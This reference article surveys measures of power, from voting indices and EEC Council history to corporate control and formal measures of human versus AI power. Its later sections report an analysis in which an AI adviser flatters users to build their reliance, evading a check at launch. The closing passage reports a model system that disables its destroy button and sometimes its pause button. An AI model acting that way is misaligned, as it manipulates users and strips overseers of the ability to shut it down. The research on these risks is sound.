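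The agents got in each other's way, even though they could pass through each other, because the simulation assigned a random reward to each combination of positions. Whenever the AI moved, the human agent faced a completely new set of rewards. The two agents' goals were unrelated, but each agent's reward still depended heavily on where the other one was. A person who doesn't mind where a robot stands would not have this problem, so part of the opposition comes from how the simulation represents goals.

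Harris called the results anecdotal examples from hundreds of experiments that covered only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. The results do prove that agents with unrelated goals can have opposed interests in power, but how common this is outside such mazes is still unknown. A correlation across positions is also different from a loss of power over time.

### What one vote is worth

A single yes-or-no vote gives the clearest comparison between the two traditions, because both can handle it. The calculation below and its variations are original to this reference.

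Suppose a voter's rewards for the two outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and that they reveal nothing about how the others will vote. Call the probability that the voter is pivotal d. When pivotal, the voter gets the better of the two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average. Otherwise the others have already settled the matter without regard to the voter's rewards, so the result is worth 1/2 on average. Hence:

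average optimal value = d × 2/3 + (1 − d) × 1/2 = 1/2 + d/6

If the outcome is permanent, this is also the voter's POWER just before the vote, because POWER leaves out the present reward and rescales the later ones.

Let d be the probability that a member's vote is decisive. If the other members vote by tossing fair coins, d is the Banzhaf measure. If they all vote yes with the same probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 as in Straffin's model, d is the Shapley-Shubik index. In a single vote, each index is therefore a rescaled version of average optimal value under its own assumption about the other voters, so a member's average optimal value rises exactly when the matching index does.

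The number 1/6 depends on the distribution of rewards. It is half the average gap between the voter's two rewards, and that gap averages 1/3 when the rewards are uniform random numbers. If each outcome were worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average gap would be 1/2 and the formula would be 1/2 + d/4. The value of a vote depends on how much the voter has at stake, which a power index leaves out.

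Under the common-probability assumption, the Shapley-Shubik values sum to 1, so adding up the formula over n voters gives n/2 + 1/6 whatever the rule, and one member's gain is another's loss. Under coin-tossing, the total is n/2 plus a sixth of the summed Banzhaf measures. This total varies with the rule, so one member's gain need not be another's loss. Average optimal value is therefore a share measure under the first assumption and an absolute measure under the second.

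Suppose a board of three people decides by unanimity, with an AI system present but unable to vote. The board then gives the AI a vote and requires any three of the four votes.

| Average optimal value | Each person, before | Each person, after | AI, before | AI, after | Total, before | Total, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others toss coins | 0.542 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 2.125 | 2.250 |
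| Others share a common probability | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 2.167 | 2.167 |

On the coin-tossing assumption, everyone gains. Each person gives up a veto but is more often able to get something passed. On the common-probability assumption, the people lose exactly what the AI gains. The two rows describe the same reform and use the same kind of measure, but they differ on whether people lost power. To choose between them, one would have to know whether the board's members tend to judge a proposal alike, which the voting rule doesn't determine.

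The formula assumes that the voter's own tastes are independent of the others' votes. If all three members of a board that decides by majority share Straffin's common probability, each member gets their preferred outcome five times out of six, and the vote is worth 0.611 to them on average, while the formula gives 0.556. The difference arises because the members are like-minded and would often have chosen the same thing anyway. Someone whose preferences an AI system happened to satisfy would be lucky in the same way, without having any more influence.

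### The size of a menu

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, find a similar link without assigning rewards. They define a person's *menu* as the set of outcomes the person could bring about by stating different preferences, given what everyone else has stated. They consider only procedures in which nobody can gain by lying about their preferences.

In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal voter's menu contains both outcomes, and any other voter's menu contains one. So:

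expected size of the menu = 1 + the probability of being pivotal

The expected size of a voter's menu is 1 + d, where d is the Banzhaf measure or the Shapley-Shubik index, depending on the assumption about the other voters. Basteck and Lojkine also prove that if a person's preferences are random and independent of the others', the expected size of their menu equals the number of possible outcomes times their chance of getting their favourite. A vote has two possible outcomes, so 2 × chance = 1 + d, and the chance is 1/2 + d/2, as Penrose found. Getting the favourite is worth 2/3 on average and missing it 1/3, so the value of the vote is again 1/2 + d/6.

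With three or more outcomes, menu size and average optimal value can disagree. Suppose Ana can always choose between two of three outcomes, while Ben is equally likely to have only one available or all three. Both have an average menu of two and a 2/3 chance of getting their favourite. But Ana's average optimal value is 2/3, while Ben's is the average of 1/2 and 3/4, or 0.625. When Ben has only one outcome available, it may be his worst, whereas Ana can always avoid hers.

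Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish a person's *freedom*, the menu of outcomes that matter to that person, from their *power over others*, the menu of outcomes that matter to other people. The two coincide in a vote, because everybody gets the same result, but differ when people receive different things. Suppose three people choose in turn from three objects. The first can have any of the three. This choice also determines whether the second person gets their favourite or next favourite, but it can never leave them with their least favourite.

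Letting everyone start with one object and trade is fairer than a queue, which keeps each person's power over any other small but fixes in advance who will have the most freedom. Trading gives each person an unlimited choice in some circumstances, but Basteck and Lojkine show that it can also let one person's choice determine which object, out of all of them, another person gets. With four or more people, no efficient procedure that groups can't manipulate both offers everyone the chance of an unlimited choice and keeps each person's power over any other to a minimum.

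### Where the match breaks

The formula for a single vote applies when voting is the only way the voter can affect anything, but people usually have private options too. Suppose a voter can choose a private alternative to the collective outcome, and its reward is another random number between 0 and 1. For example, a resident who dislikes the block's heating decision might buy a heater. The voter's average optimal value becomes 2/3 + d/12. A resident with no influence over the vote now does as well as a dictator who has no private alternative, and being pivotal adds only half as much value as it did without the alternative. If an AI system took away people's votes and gave each of them a heater, their power indices would fall to zero while their average optimal value rose.

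The two kinds of measure can still match when there are several decisions. If a voter takes part in separate votes and the rewards add up, so do the values. The match fails once the voter can exchange influence on one decision for influence on another. Suppose a voter has a single casting vote to use in either of two decisions. If someone else picks the decision, the vote adds 1/6 to the voter's total reward on average. If the voter can use it wherever more is at stake, it adds 7/30, which is 40 per cent more. The voter's chance of being pivotal, averaged over the two decisions, is the same in both cases, because the voter decides exactly one of them.

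The two kinds of measure disagree even more clearly about control of the agenda. Suppose a chair without a vote can put any one of three proposals to a committee, or none, and the committee accepts any proposal with probability one half. The chair's Banzhaf measure is zero because the chair has no vote. But if the rewards for the three proposals and the status quo are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, the chair's average optimal value is 0.65, compared with 0.583 for a member of a three-person majority committee that votes on a single given proposal.

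Being pivotal can be worthless to a voter who doesn't know which result their vote will produce. A staircase light with a switch at each end goes on if one switch is up and the other down. Whoever stands upstairs is always pivotal, because flipping the switch always changes the light. But someone who can't see the light or the other switch can't know whether to flip it, and gets the result they want only half the time. The formula would give this person 2/3, but the right answer is 1/2. The formula works for ordinary voting rules because switching a vote to yes never changes the result from yes to no. Sher (2018), in *Freedom and Voting Power*, proves that being pivotal is a reliable measure of voting power only in elections with this property, and that in general it gives only an upper limit.

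A different problem arises when players move in sequence. Stavrianos's POWER holds the other players' strategies fixed, so an agent can never gain by having fewer options, but in reality the others respond. Turner gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options but is much more likely to win, because the other driver now has to swerve. Turner regarded this kind of power as outside the scope of the definition. Basteck and Lojkine's menu approach has the same limitation, and they hope to extend it to cases where other players adapt.

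### From an AI's gain to a human loss

An AI system's gain in POWER implies an equal loss for others if everyone's rewards always add up to the same total and everyone already responds as well as possible. Few dealings between people and AI systems meet either condition. Trade, medicine and research can make everyone better off, and people often fail to respond in the best way to a machine they don't understand.

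Basteck and Lojkine's work suggests a weaker condition than opposed goals. Some of the procedures they consider can be improved on, meaning that another honest procedure would leave everyone at least as well off and somebody better off. In that case one person's freedom can grow without anyone else's shrinking. For example, a committee that always keeps the status quo could allow changes that all its members prefer, and none of them would have less freedom. Once no such improvement is left, one person can gain freedom only if someone else loses some. An AI system's gain is therefore more likely to reduce people's freedom when they were already making full use of what was available than when the AI opens up possibilities that nobody had.

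People can also lose power when the agent who causes the loss gains no POWER. Dan's friends lost power when he became stubborn, and the person playing matching pennies lost power when the AI began to mix heads and tails, but neither Dan nor the AI gained any POWER. Anyone who tracks only an AI system's POWER score can therefore miss a human loss.

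## Do power indices describe influence outside a formal vote?

A power index is calculated from a decision rule, but much of the influence that people have, and might lose to AI systems, is exercised outside votes. Even where there is a vote, the rule can be a poor guide to who has influence. Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community is the textbook example of a voter with zero measured power, and it shows how much influence an index can leave out.

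Under the 1958 weights, Luxembourg's single vote could never decide whether a proposal reached the 12 votes it needed. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that this made Luxembourg's vote irrelevant only in weighted votes on proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also needed the support of four of the six countries. If France, Germany and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, a proposal had its 12 votes but only three countries, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth. Luxembourg's vote was decisive in only this one of the 32 ways the other five could vote, so its Banzhaf measure under this rule was 1/32.

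CVCE (2006), a documentation centre on European integration, records that until December 1965 a large number of decisions required unanimity rather than a weighted vote. Under unanimity Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure was again 1/32, but its position was much stronger because it could block any decision. Luxembourg's score on Coleman's power to prevent action was 1 under unanimity and only 1/13 under the rule that required four countries.

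Luxembourg helped settle how the Council would vote even though its power index was zero. According to Deschamps, in *More than ‘honest brokers’*, majority voting was due to become normal on 1 January 1966. France feared being outvoted on farm policy and boycotted the Council from June 1965 to January 1966. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the meetings that ended the boycott. Mayer credits him with proposing the compromise, under which ministers would keep negotiating whenever a country's vital interests were at stake. This gave each country an informal veto.

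Luxembourg also had close allies in Belgium and the Netherlands. Mayer calculates what happens under the plain 12-vote rule if the three decide among themselves by majority and then cast their five votes together.

| | Banzhaf measure, separate | Banzhaf measure, bloc | Shapley-Shubik index, separate | Shapley-Shubik index, bloc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
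| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.100 |

Luxembourg settles the bloc's position when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which happens half the time. The bloc is pivotal when exactly two of the three large countries vote yes, which happens three times in eight, so Luxembourg is pivotal with probability 3/16. On the Banzhaf measure nobody loses from the arrangement, while on the Shapley-Shubik index Luxembourg gains entirely at the expense of its two partners. Mayer infers that the three acted together from their long history of cooperation, not from voting records, so the table describes influence that Luxembourg probably had but that nobody has observed.

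When three new members joined in 1973, the amended Article 148 in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gave Luxembourg 2 of the 58 votes, with a threshold of 41. Herne and Nurmi (1993), in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council*, remark that, oddly, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell while its power index rose. Luxembourg could now decide the result whenever the other members cast exactly 40 votes in favour, which happens in 5 of the 256 ways they can vote.

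### Voters who don't toss coins

Luxembourg's power index under the 12-vote rule is zero whatever one assumes about how countries vote. Most other index values depend on such an assumption. The Banzhaf measure is based on the assumption that voters toss coins, which can be tested. If they did, results would be closer in larger electorates, and a state with four times as many voters would typically have half the winning margin in percentage terms.

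Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing model against state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to an exponent. The exponent would be −0.5 under coin-tossing and 0 if the number of voters made no difference. The best fit was −0.16. They also fitted the curve to elections for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national offices in Europe, and the exponent was always closer to 0 than to −0.5.

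To find out why, they took the presidential vote in each congressional district, adjusted each year's figures to make the national vote a tie, and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. The best fit was now −0.494, almost exactly what coin-tossing predicts. Real elections differ because opinion swings across whole states, regions and countries at once. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but it doesn't vote like 38 independent Vermonts, whose swings would mostly cancel out.

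These results undermine Penrose's square root rule, which would give a nation of 400 million ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. Gelman and colleagues estimate that a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly as the 0.9th power of the number of voters. A rule based on that estimate would give the larger nation about 63 times as many votes. They don't recommend a 0.9-power rule, because simple proportionality is close to it and easier to explain.

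Defenders of the indices reply that the indices are meant to assess the voting rule, not to predict behaviour. Dennis Leech, an economist who has calculated indices for many institutions, argues that every combination of votes should count equally because every voter has the right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that one can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations equally. Straffin's common probability does this, and it implies a 1/n chance of deciding an election, which is much closer to what they found. They accept that a constitution should ignore passing patterns, and nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it leans so far to one side. But they think an assumption used to design a constitution should be right on average.

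Leech's defence justifies using the indices to compare two voting rules for the same council, where the aim is to isolate the effect of the rules, but it doesn't justify Penrose's recommendation, which depends on how often millions of citizens split almost evenly. However, election returns can't show how fifteen ministers vote in a council.

A laboratory experiment was more favorable to the indices. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, subjects traded votes in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power that blocks of votes gave their holders, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. The experimenters designed the chat rooms to exclude political forces other than vote-trading, so the result supports the indices mainly where people have only votes to bargain with.

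### What governments want

Garrett and Tsebelis rejected power indices in the European Union for other reasons. An index for the Council of Ministers leaves out how the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament respond to one another. It also leaves out what governments want, so it treats an alliance of governments at opposite extremes as just as likely as one of governments with similar positions. They called for a moratorium on index-based studies.

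Felsenthal and Machover reply to the first point that several bodies' rules can be combined into a single larger rule, much as Mayer does with the Benelux countries. On the second, they see it as a merit that an index treats the rule as an empty shell. They argue that a constitution shouldn't be built around current alliances, because governments change, and Britain and Spain may be opposed on fishing but close on the next issue. They agree that a study of actual influence has to include preferences, but they want to add these to the existing measures to show how much of a member's influence comes from the rule.

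Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, proposed a way to measure influence outside a formal vote. For a single decision, they ask how the outcome would have differed if one member had acted differently. They then average the answer over the situations that might arise to get the member's power in advance. Suppose three people set a budget by majority, and their ideal figures are 20, 50 and 80. The budget will be 50. If the middle member had wanted 51, the budget would have been 51, while a small change in either of the others' ideal figures would have made no difference. The middle member therefore has all the power over this decision. If each member is equally likely to be in the middle, each averages 1/3, which is their Shapley-Shubik index. If one member is nearly always in the middle, that member's average is close to 1. Napel and Widgrén (2009) later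 applied the framework to the EU.

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that no index based on preferences could measure power. In their view power is a general ability, just as sugar is soluble whether or not anyone drops it in water. A member's power lies in the strategies the rules make available, and the member's preferences determine only whether the member uses them.

Napel and Widgrén (2005) agree in their reply, *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, that liking an outcome doesn't give anyone power over it. But what a person can bring about depends on what others will do, which depends on the others' preferences and sometimes on what they believe that person prefers. What Muammar Gaddafi, then ruler of Libya, could buy with his oil money depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals. Napel and Widgrén also doubt that one can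 separate preferences from constraints. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from the options of someone with a phobia of lifts, but not from those of someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Strong dislike shades into phobia, so there is no obvious place to draw the line.

Napel and Widgrén seem right that a person's power depends on other people's preferences, since the friends ordering a pizza have total power only because they defer to one another. Braham and Holler have a stronger case that power doesn't depend on the person's own preferences, since a friend who hates anchovies could still order them. Stavrianos's version of POWER is consistent with both points, but it doesn't work in Gaddafi's case, where the other players' strategies change with what they believe about his goals.

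### Power and luck

Barry asked in the title of his 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. People can get what they want because they influenced the outcome, or because it would have suited them anyway. If Luxembourg had always agreed with Belgium and the other members had voted by coin toss, Luxembourg would have been on the winning side 59 per cent of the time under the 12-vote rule, as often as Belgium, though its own vote could never have changed the result. Napel notes that success is a reliable guide to a voter's power only if all combinations of votes are equally likely, which is not the case when some voters tend to agree.

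The first attempt at a preference-based power index for the EU confused influence with getting outcomes one likes. In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt measured a member's power by how close decisions came, on average, to the member's ideal, compared with how close they came to the ideal of an outsider with no say. Napel and Widgrén objected with the example of a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, which the group accepts or rejects by majority vote. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. He tends to like what his brother likes, so the afternoons suit him better than they suit the boys who vote, and he would score higher on the index than they do.

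Felsenthal and Machover showed that the index does measure power in one special case. If everyone's ideals are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in a symmetrical space, such as a circle, the index equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. Luck is then the same for everyone, so any difference in success must come from influence. In other cases, we can't tell from how often people get the decisions they want whether they had any part in making them.

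### Before anyone votes

Herne and Nurmi list agenda control among the factors that power indices leave out. They cite a 1979 theorem by Richard McKelvey, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, someone who controls the order of majority votes can lead a committee from any outcome to any other, as long as members vote for the option they prefer each time. An example with three members and three options is enough to show how this works.

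| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Park | Library | Pool |
| Member 2 | Library | Pool | Park |
| Member 3 | Pool | Park | Library |

Suppose a majority of three members prefers the park to the library, the library to the pool, and the pool to the park. A chair who wants the pool can put the park against the library first, so that the park wins and then loses to the pool. If the first vote is between the library and the pool, the park wins in the end, and if it is between the pool and the park, the library does. The chair can get any of the three options by choosing the order, without casting a vote, while each member's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3.

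Members can defend themselves by looking ahead. If the pool comes last, member 1 can see that choosing the park will lead to the pool, and so votes for the library, which wins both rounds. But in this example, a chair who expects this can still get any result by choosing a different order. Herne and Nurmi think strategic voting limits an agenda-setter only to some extent. The European Commission has no vote in the Council. Mayer mentions several studies that treat it as powerless in today's legislative procedure, but in 1993 Herne and Nurmi regarded it as the real base of power in the Community.

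In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three kinds of power: winning open disagreements, keeping issues off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they never raise a complaint. One can add an agenda-setter to a voting model, but the third kind is harder to include. Suppose a newspaper owner persuades every voter in a town to oppose a new tax. The voters' Banzhaf measures stay the same, and so does their average optimal value, which doesn't depend on the goals they actually have. Both measures would also stay the same if an adviser without a vote persuaded them.

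Dahl's measure can register the owner's power only if someone can find out how the voters would have felt about the tax without the newspaper.

### From councils to companies

A simple game requires a list of players, an outcome, and a statement of which groups of players are sufficient to bring that outcome about, so it can be defined without a formal vote. A treaty or a company's articles may supply all three. Elsewhere an analyst has to choose them, and each choice can change the resulting power indices.

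Suppose Ana owns 40 per cent of a holding company, and Ben and Clara own 30 per cent each. The holding company owns 51 per cent of an airline, and Ana owns the other 49 per cent directly. Ana is entitled to about 69 per cent of the airline's profits, but Ben and Clara can outvote her in the holding company and so control the airline.

If the players are the airline's registered shareholders, the holding company is a dictator and Ana has no power. If they are the three people, any two of them can control the airline, and each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. The result also depends on how control is defined. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for measuring control through chains of shareholdings, one of which treats a stake above a fixed threshold, such as 20 per cent, as sufficient. By that test, Ana, Ben and Clara would each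 control the holding company alone.

Real chains can be long, and companies may own shares in one another. Karos and Peters (2015) model control of each company as a separate simple game, in which a group wins if it controls the company directly or through others. Their index adds up each player's Shapley-Shubik values across these games. In the game for the holding company, the three people get 1/3 each. In the game for the airline, the holding company is also a player and gets 1/2 because it can control the airline without help, while the people get 1/6 each. All four therefore have a total of 1/2, but the index makes a deduction for companies that others control, which puts the holding company below its owners.

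Abeltino and colleagues describe another method, the Network Power Index, which works by simulation. It repeatedly draws a random order of each company's shareholders, gives control to the pivotal one, and traces the effects through the network. In these simulations, the holding company always controls the airline, and each person controls the holding company a third of the time. The method identifies the people at the top of the chain but assigns little power to intermediaries such as large asset managers, so Mizuno and colleagues devised a version in 2023 that also counts the value passing through each link.

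A simpler approach ignores voting and passes influence along the chain in proportion to shareholdings, as in Google's ranking of web pages. Abeltino and colleagues object that a shareholder can receive a lot of influence this way and still lack the votes to decide anything. But the indices can give the same shareholder very different scores, which is a weakness of their own.

Shapley and his student Xingwei Hu extended the method to organisations in 2003. Each member has a *command game*, which specifies the groups that can determine what that member does. For example, an office might have a director who needs the deputy's agreement to act, a deputy who takes orders from the director, and a clerk who takes orders from the deputy. The table gives each person's Shapley-Shubik index in each command game.

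| Whose actions | Director's power | Deputy's power | Clerk's power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Deputy's | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk's | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Commanding someone who commands many others should count for more than commanding someone who commands nobody. Hu and Shapley therefore define an *authority distribution*, a set of scores adding up to 1. Each person's score is the sum, over all members, of the person's power over that member multiplied by that member's score. Here the director has 2/3, the deputy 1/3 and the clerk nothing. The director's score meets the definition because half of their own 2/3 plus all of the deputy's 1/3 equals 2/3.

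Now suppose the director has come to sign whatever the clerk drafts, without reading it or consulting the deputy. The clerk then has all the power in the director's command game, and each of the three has a score of 1/3. The calculation is valid in both cases, so to know which table describes the office, someone has to find out whether the director ever sends a draft back.

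## What measures compare human power with AI power directly?

In that office, the clerk gained power because the director stopped reading the drafts. People can similarly give AI systems influence by no longer checking them. Several researchers have proposed measures relevant to such cases, though not all of them cover both the people and the AI system.

### Power over a teammate

One of the earlier measures involves no people at all. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards together. They worried that one faulty or hostile member could ruin the result for everyone, as a single idle worker can stop an assembly line. They measure one agent's power over another by the damage it could do in a single step:

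power of j over i = i's expected reward if everyone carries on as usual − i's expected reward if j makes its most harmful move now

Like Dahl's measure, this measure takes the difference between two cases, so harm that j can't avoid causing doesn't count. If every action available to j leaves i ten points worse off, j has no power over i.

In Li and Dennis's main example, two players choose at the same time. Choosing X gives a player 3, or nothing if the other player attacks, and choosing Y gives 2 whatever happens. The other player therefore has a power of 3 over someone who chooses X and none over someone who chooses Y. Li and Dennis train agents to maximise their reward minus λ times the power that others have over them, where the designer picks λ. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so once λ is above 1/3, an agent chooses Y and gives up a third of its reward for safety.

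They apply this penalty in every situation, including those that arise only after a teammate has misbehaved. If they applied it only at the start, the agents would trust a teammate more after it had failed, because the model allows each failure to happen only once.

The measure is relational and absolute. Each player has a power of 3 over the other if both choose X and no power if both choose Y. The measure would apply equally well to a person who earns 3 by relying on an AI service and 2 by doing without it. But the service's power over the person would rise whenever the service became more useful, because the person would have more to lose. The measure would also miss an AI system that could do great harm only through a long series of small steps.

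### What a person can guarantee

Oberman models an adviser that can't act for itself. Each time a person chooses, there is a probability ε that they do what the advice directs. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway:

what happens next = (1 − ε) × the result of the person's own choice + ε × the result of following the advice

The "×" here means that each result occurs with that probability. ε measures the person's reliance on the adviser, and the adviser's own messages change it:

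next reliance = (1 − δ) × present reliance + η × (1 − present reliance)

The number η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A flattering or engaging message has a high η. If every message has an η of 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, it grows from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.05, it levels off at 2/3.

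Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting. It must not average over a distribution of possible goals, because the person has particular goals. It must measure the ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes happen to be. The AI's power must be zero when its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an agent acting directly when the person follows every message. The measure must also allow subtraction, so that we can calculate how much power the person has lost.

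He rejects POWER because it breaks the first two conditions. It depends on a distribution of goals, which its critics object to, and it gives a high score to someone who gets high rewards whatever they do. Empowerment, which measures how much information actions carry about later states, meets those two conditions but not the last. It doesn't depend on what the person values, so a fall in it doesn't show what they have lost by their own standards.

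His alternative is a guarantee:

guaranteed value = the best result the person can secure through their own choices if the adviser sends whatever messages are worst for them

He calculates this for every goal the person might have, and the person's power is the whole collection of guarantees. One position gives more power than another only if its guarantees are at least as high for every goal. This resembles Tarsney's inclusion relation and also leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere. To get a single number, he uses the goals that the person had before meeting the adviser.

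That single number has a weakness he criticises in POWER. If the person's favourite outcome will happen whatever anyone does, their guaranteed value is at its maximum even though they influence nothing. Only the full collection reveals this, because the same person's guaranteed value for the opposite goal would be zero.

Oberman measures the AI's power differently, as the furthest it can shift the probabilities of outcomes from what they would be if the person acted alone. In a single step, this shift is at most ε. The measure counts the ability to cause damage as power, which Oberman thinks is right for a measure of threat.

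His main result is that more reliance never raises any of the person's guarantees, and can lower them. If one adviser influences 30 per cent of your choices and another influences 50 per cent, the second can imitate the first by using its extra influence to tell you to do what you were about to do anyway. So the second adviser could do any harm that the first could.

One of the proof's two assumptions is that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done. Oberman thinks this is realistic for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text. Without this assumption, the result can fail. For example, if an adviser could only give directions better than any the person could find, more reliance would raise the guarantee.

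The other assumption is that people who don't follow the advice ignore it completely. A real driver might hear "turn left", guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman shows that, as reliance goes from none to total, such a driver loses as much overall as one who ignores the advice, but whether the loss grows steadily in between is an open question.

He also proves that the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and each round's reward is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the total reward is at most 10. Following bad advice 5 per cent of the time (ε = 0.05) could lose up to 5 of that, because one mistake can reduce the reward in every later round.

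### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman's smallest example shows when an adviser would gain from building up a person's reliance on it. In every round, the person can do a hard task they value at 1 or an easy one they value at 0. Without the adviser, they always do the hard one. The adviser steers them towards the easy one, and the only question is whether it also tries to increase their reliance.

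The adviser's reward is the person's approval. A straight answer earns 1. A flattering answer earns 0.9 because it is slightly less useful, but it raises reliance by 1 per cent of the remaining distance to its maximum. The current level of reliance is added to approval, since people who defer to an adviser question it less. Reliance doesn't fade within a session but resets to zero between sessions. The discount factor is 0.95.

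Flattery in the opening round costs 0.1 at once and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. In a session of fifteen rounds there are fourteen later ones, and in a session of sixteen there are fifteen:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.102

Flattery is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 0.1, so with fifteen rounds the best strategy is never to flatter, and with sixteen it is to flatter. The adviser and its reward are the same in both cases.

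The switch matters mainly because it shows that the adviser has an incentive to flatter, since it does little harm in that session. Over sixteen rounds, it is worthwhile for the adviser to flatter only once, which raises reliance to 1 per cent and lowers the person's guaranteed value from 1 to 0.99 a round. But if the adviser's memory is never reset, by the same calculation it is worthwhile to flatter for 64 rounds in a row, until the person follows about 47 per cent of the advice and can guarantee only 0.53 a round. A check at launch, when reliance is zero, would not detect this. The numbers are illustrative, and Oberman has no data on how fast real users come to defer.

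The guarantee can fall even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the adviser only ever recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person still gets 1 a round, but at 47 per cent reliance they can guarantee only 0.53, because they couldn't fully resist if the adviser changed its behaviour. Here Oberman follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, whether or not they ever do. Oberman's overall figure for the person's loss treats the kind adviser more generously:

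loss = damage already done + guarantee given up − credit for actual help

For the kind adviser, this is zero. Damage already done is separate because it can last after the person stops relying on the adviser. If an adviser talks someone into selling their car, limiting the adviser's future influence won't bring the car back.

Each guarantee is relational because it depends on what the adviser could say, but it is also an absolute quantity. In the example, the person's guaranteed value and the AI's one-step power sum to 1, but they don't in general. If the advice affects only things the person doesn't care about, the AI's power grows while the person's guarantee for their own goals stays the same.

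Oberman leaves out the loss of skills and changes in what people want. His measure detects that the driver has come to defer, but it compares them with the same driver if they still remembered the way home.

### How many goals people can reach

Oberman analyses how an AI system whose aim is something other than human power erodes that power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose making human power the system's aim. Oberman considers their 2025 proposal of this kind the closest to his own construction.

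Their system doesn't try to learn what people actually want. They think that human goals change too much, and are too hard to infer, for that to be safe. Instead it considers a wide range of possible goals, each defined as the set of situations in which a person would regard it as achieved. It also has a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, including their mistakes. A person's *capability* for a goal is their chance of reaching it, discounted for delay:

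capability = 1 if the person has already reached the goal; otherwise γ × the average capability at the next step

Heitzig and Potham then combine a person's capabilities:

individual power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of capability²

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions that allow any exponent above 1, and they argue for 2. Squaring gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. If Ana can reach either of two goals for certain, and Ben has an even chance of reaching whichever of four goals he picks, their capabilities both add up to 2. But the squares add up to 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so Ana has 1 bit of power and Ben has none. Because of the logarithm, power in unrelated areas adds up. Someone who can choose among four meals and eight films has 32 combinations, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

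The next step combines people:

group power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The number ξ sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a group power of 2. If one rises to 5 bits and the other falls to 1, the total is unchanged, but group power falls to 0.91. If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, group power falls however much the other gains. Heitzig and Potham chose conditions that would have this effect because their main worry is disempowerment.

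The last formula covers time and chance:

long-term power = −log₂ of the average of (the sum, over future times t, of γᵗ × 2^(−η × group power at t))^ρ

Here η penalises periods of low power and ρ penalises uncertainty. When ξ, η and ρ are all 1, each person adds a penalty at each moment of 1 divided by the sum of their squared capabilities, and the system tries to keep the expected total low. Someone with one attainable goal adds 1, someone with two adds a half, and someone with a thousand adds a thousandth. A system with this aim would mostly help people who have few options. Heitzig and Potham have the system favour high-scoring actions rather than always choose the highest-scoring one, because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power.

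In several simple models, such a system would limit how many options it offers, since people make more mistakes with long menus, and would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If people err 10 per cent of the time, their capability to get what they want is 0.891 when the system obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 when it asks twice.

The menu result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the measure can favour a menu from which people often pick the wrong option. In one of the models, a person who chooses carefully but not perfectly scores highest with about 19 options, yet picks the one they want only 53 per cent of the time. With five options they would pick it 83 per cent of the time, but the measure scores the shorter menu lower because it contains fewer goals.

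The system's response to being switched off is more worrying. In most versions of the model, the system lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove help that people depend on. It may disable the pause button as well if people press the buttons too often or rely too heavily on its help, since greater dependence gives it more reason to resist being switched off.

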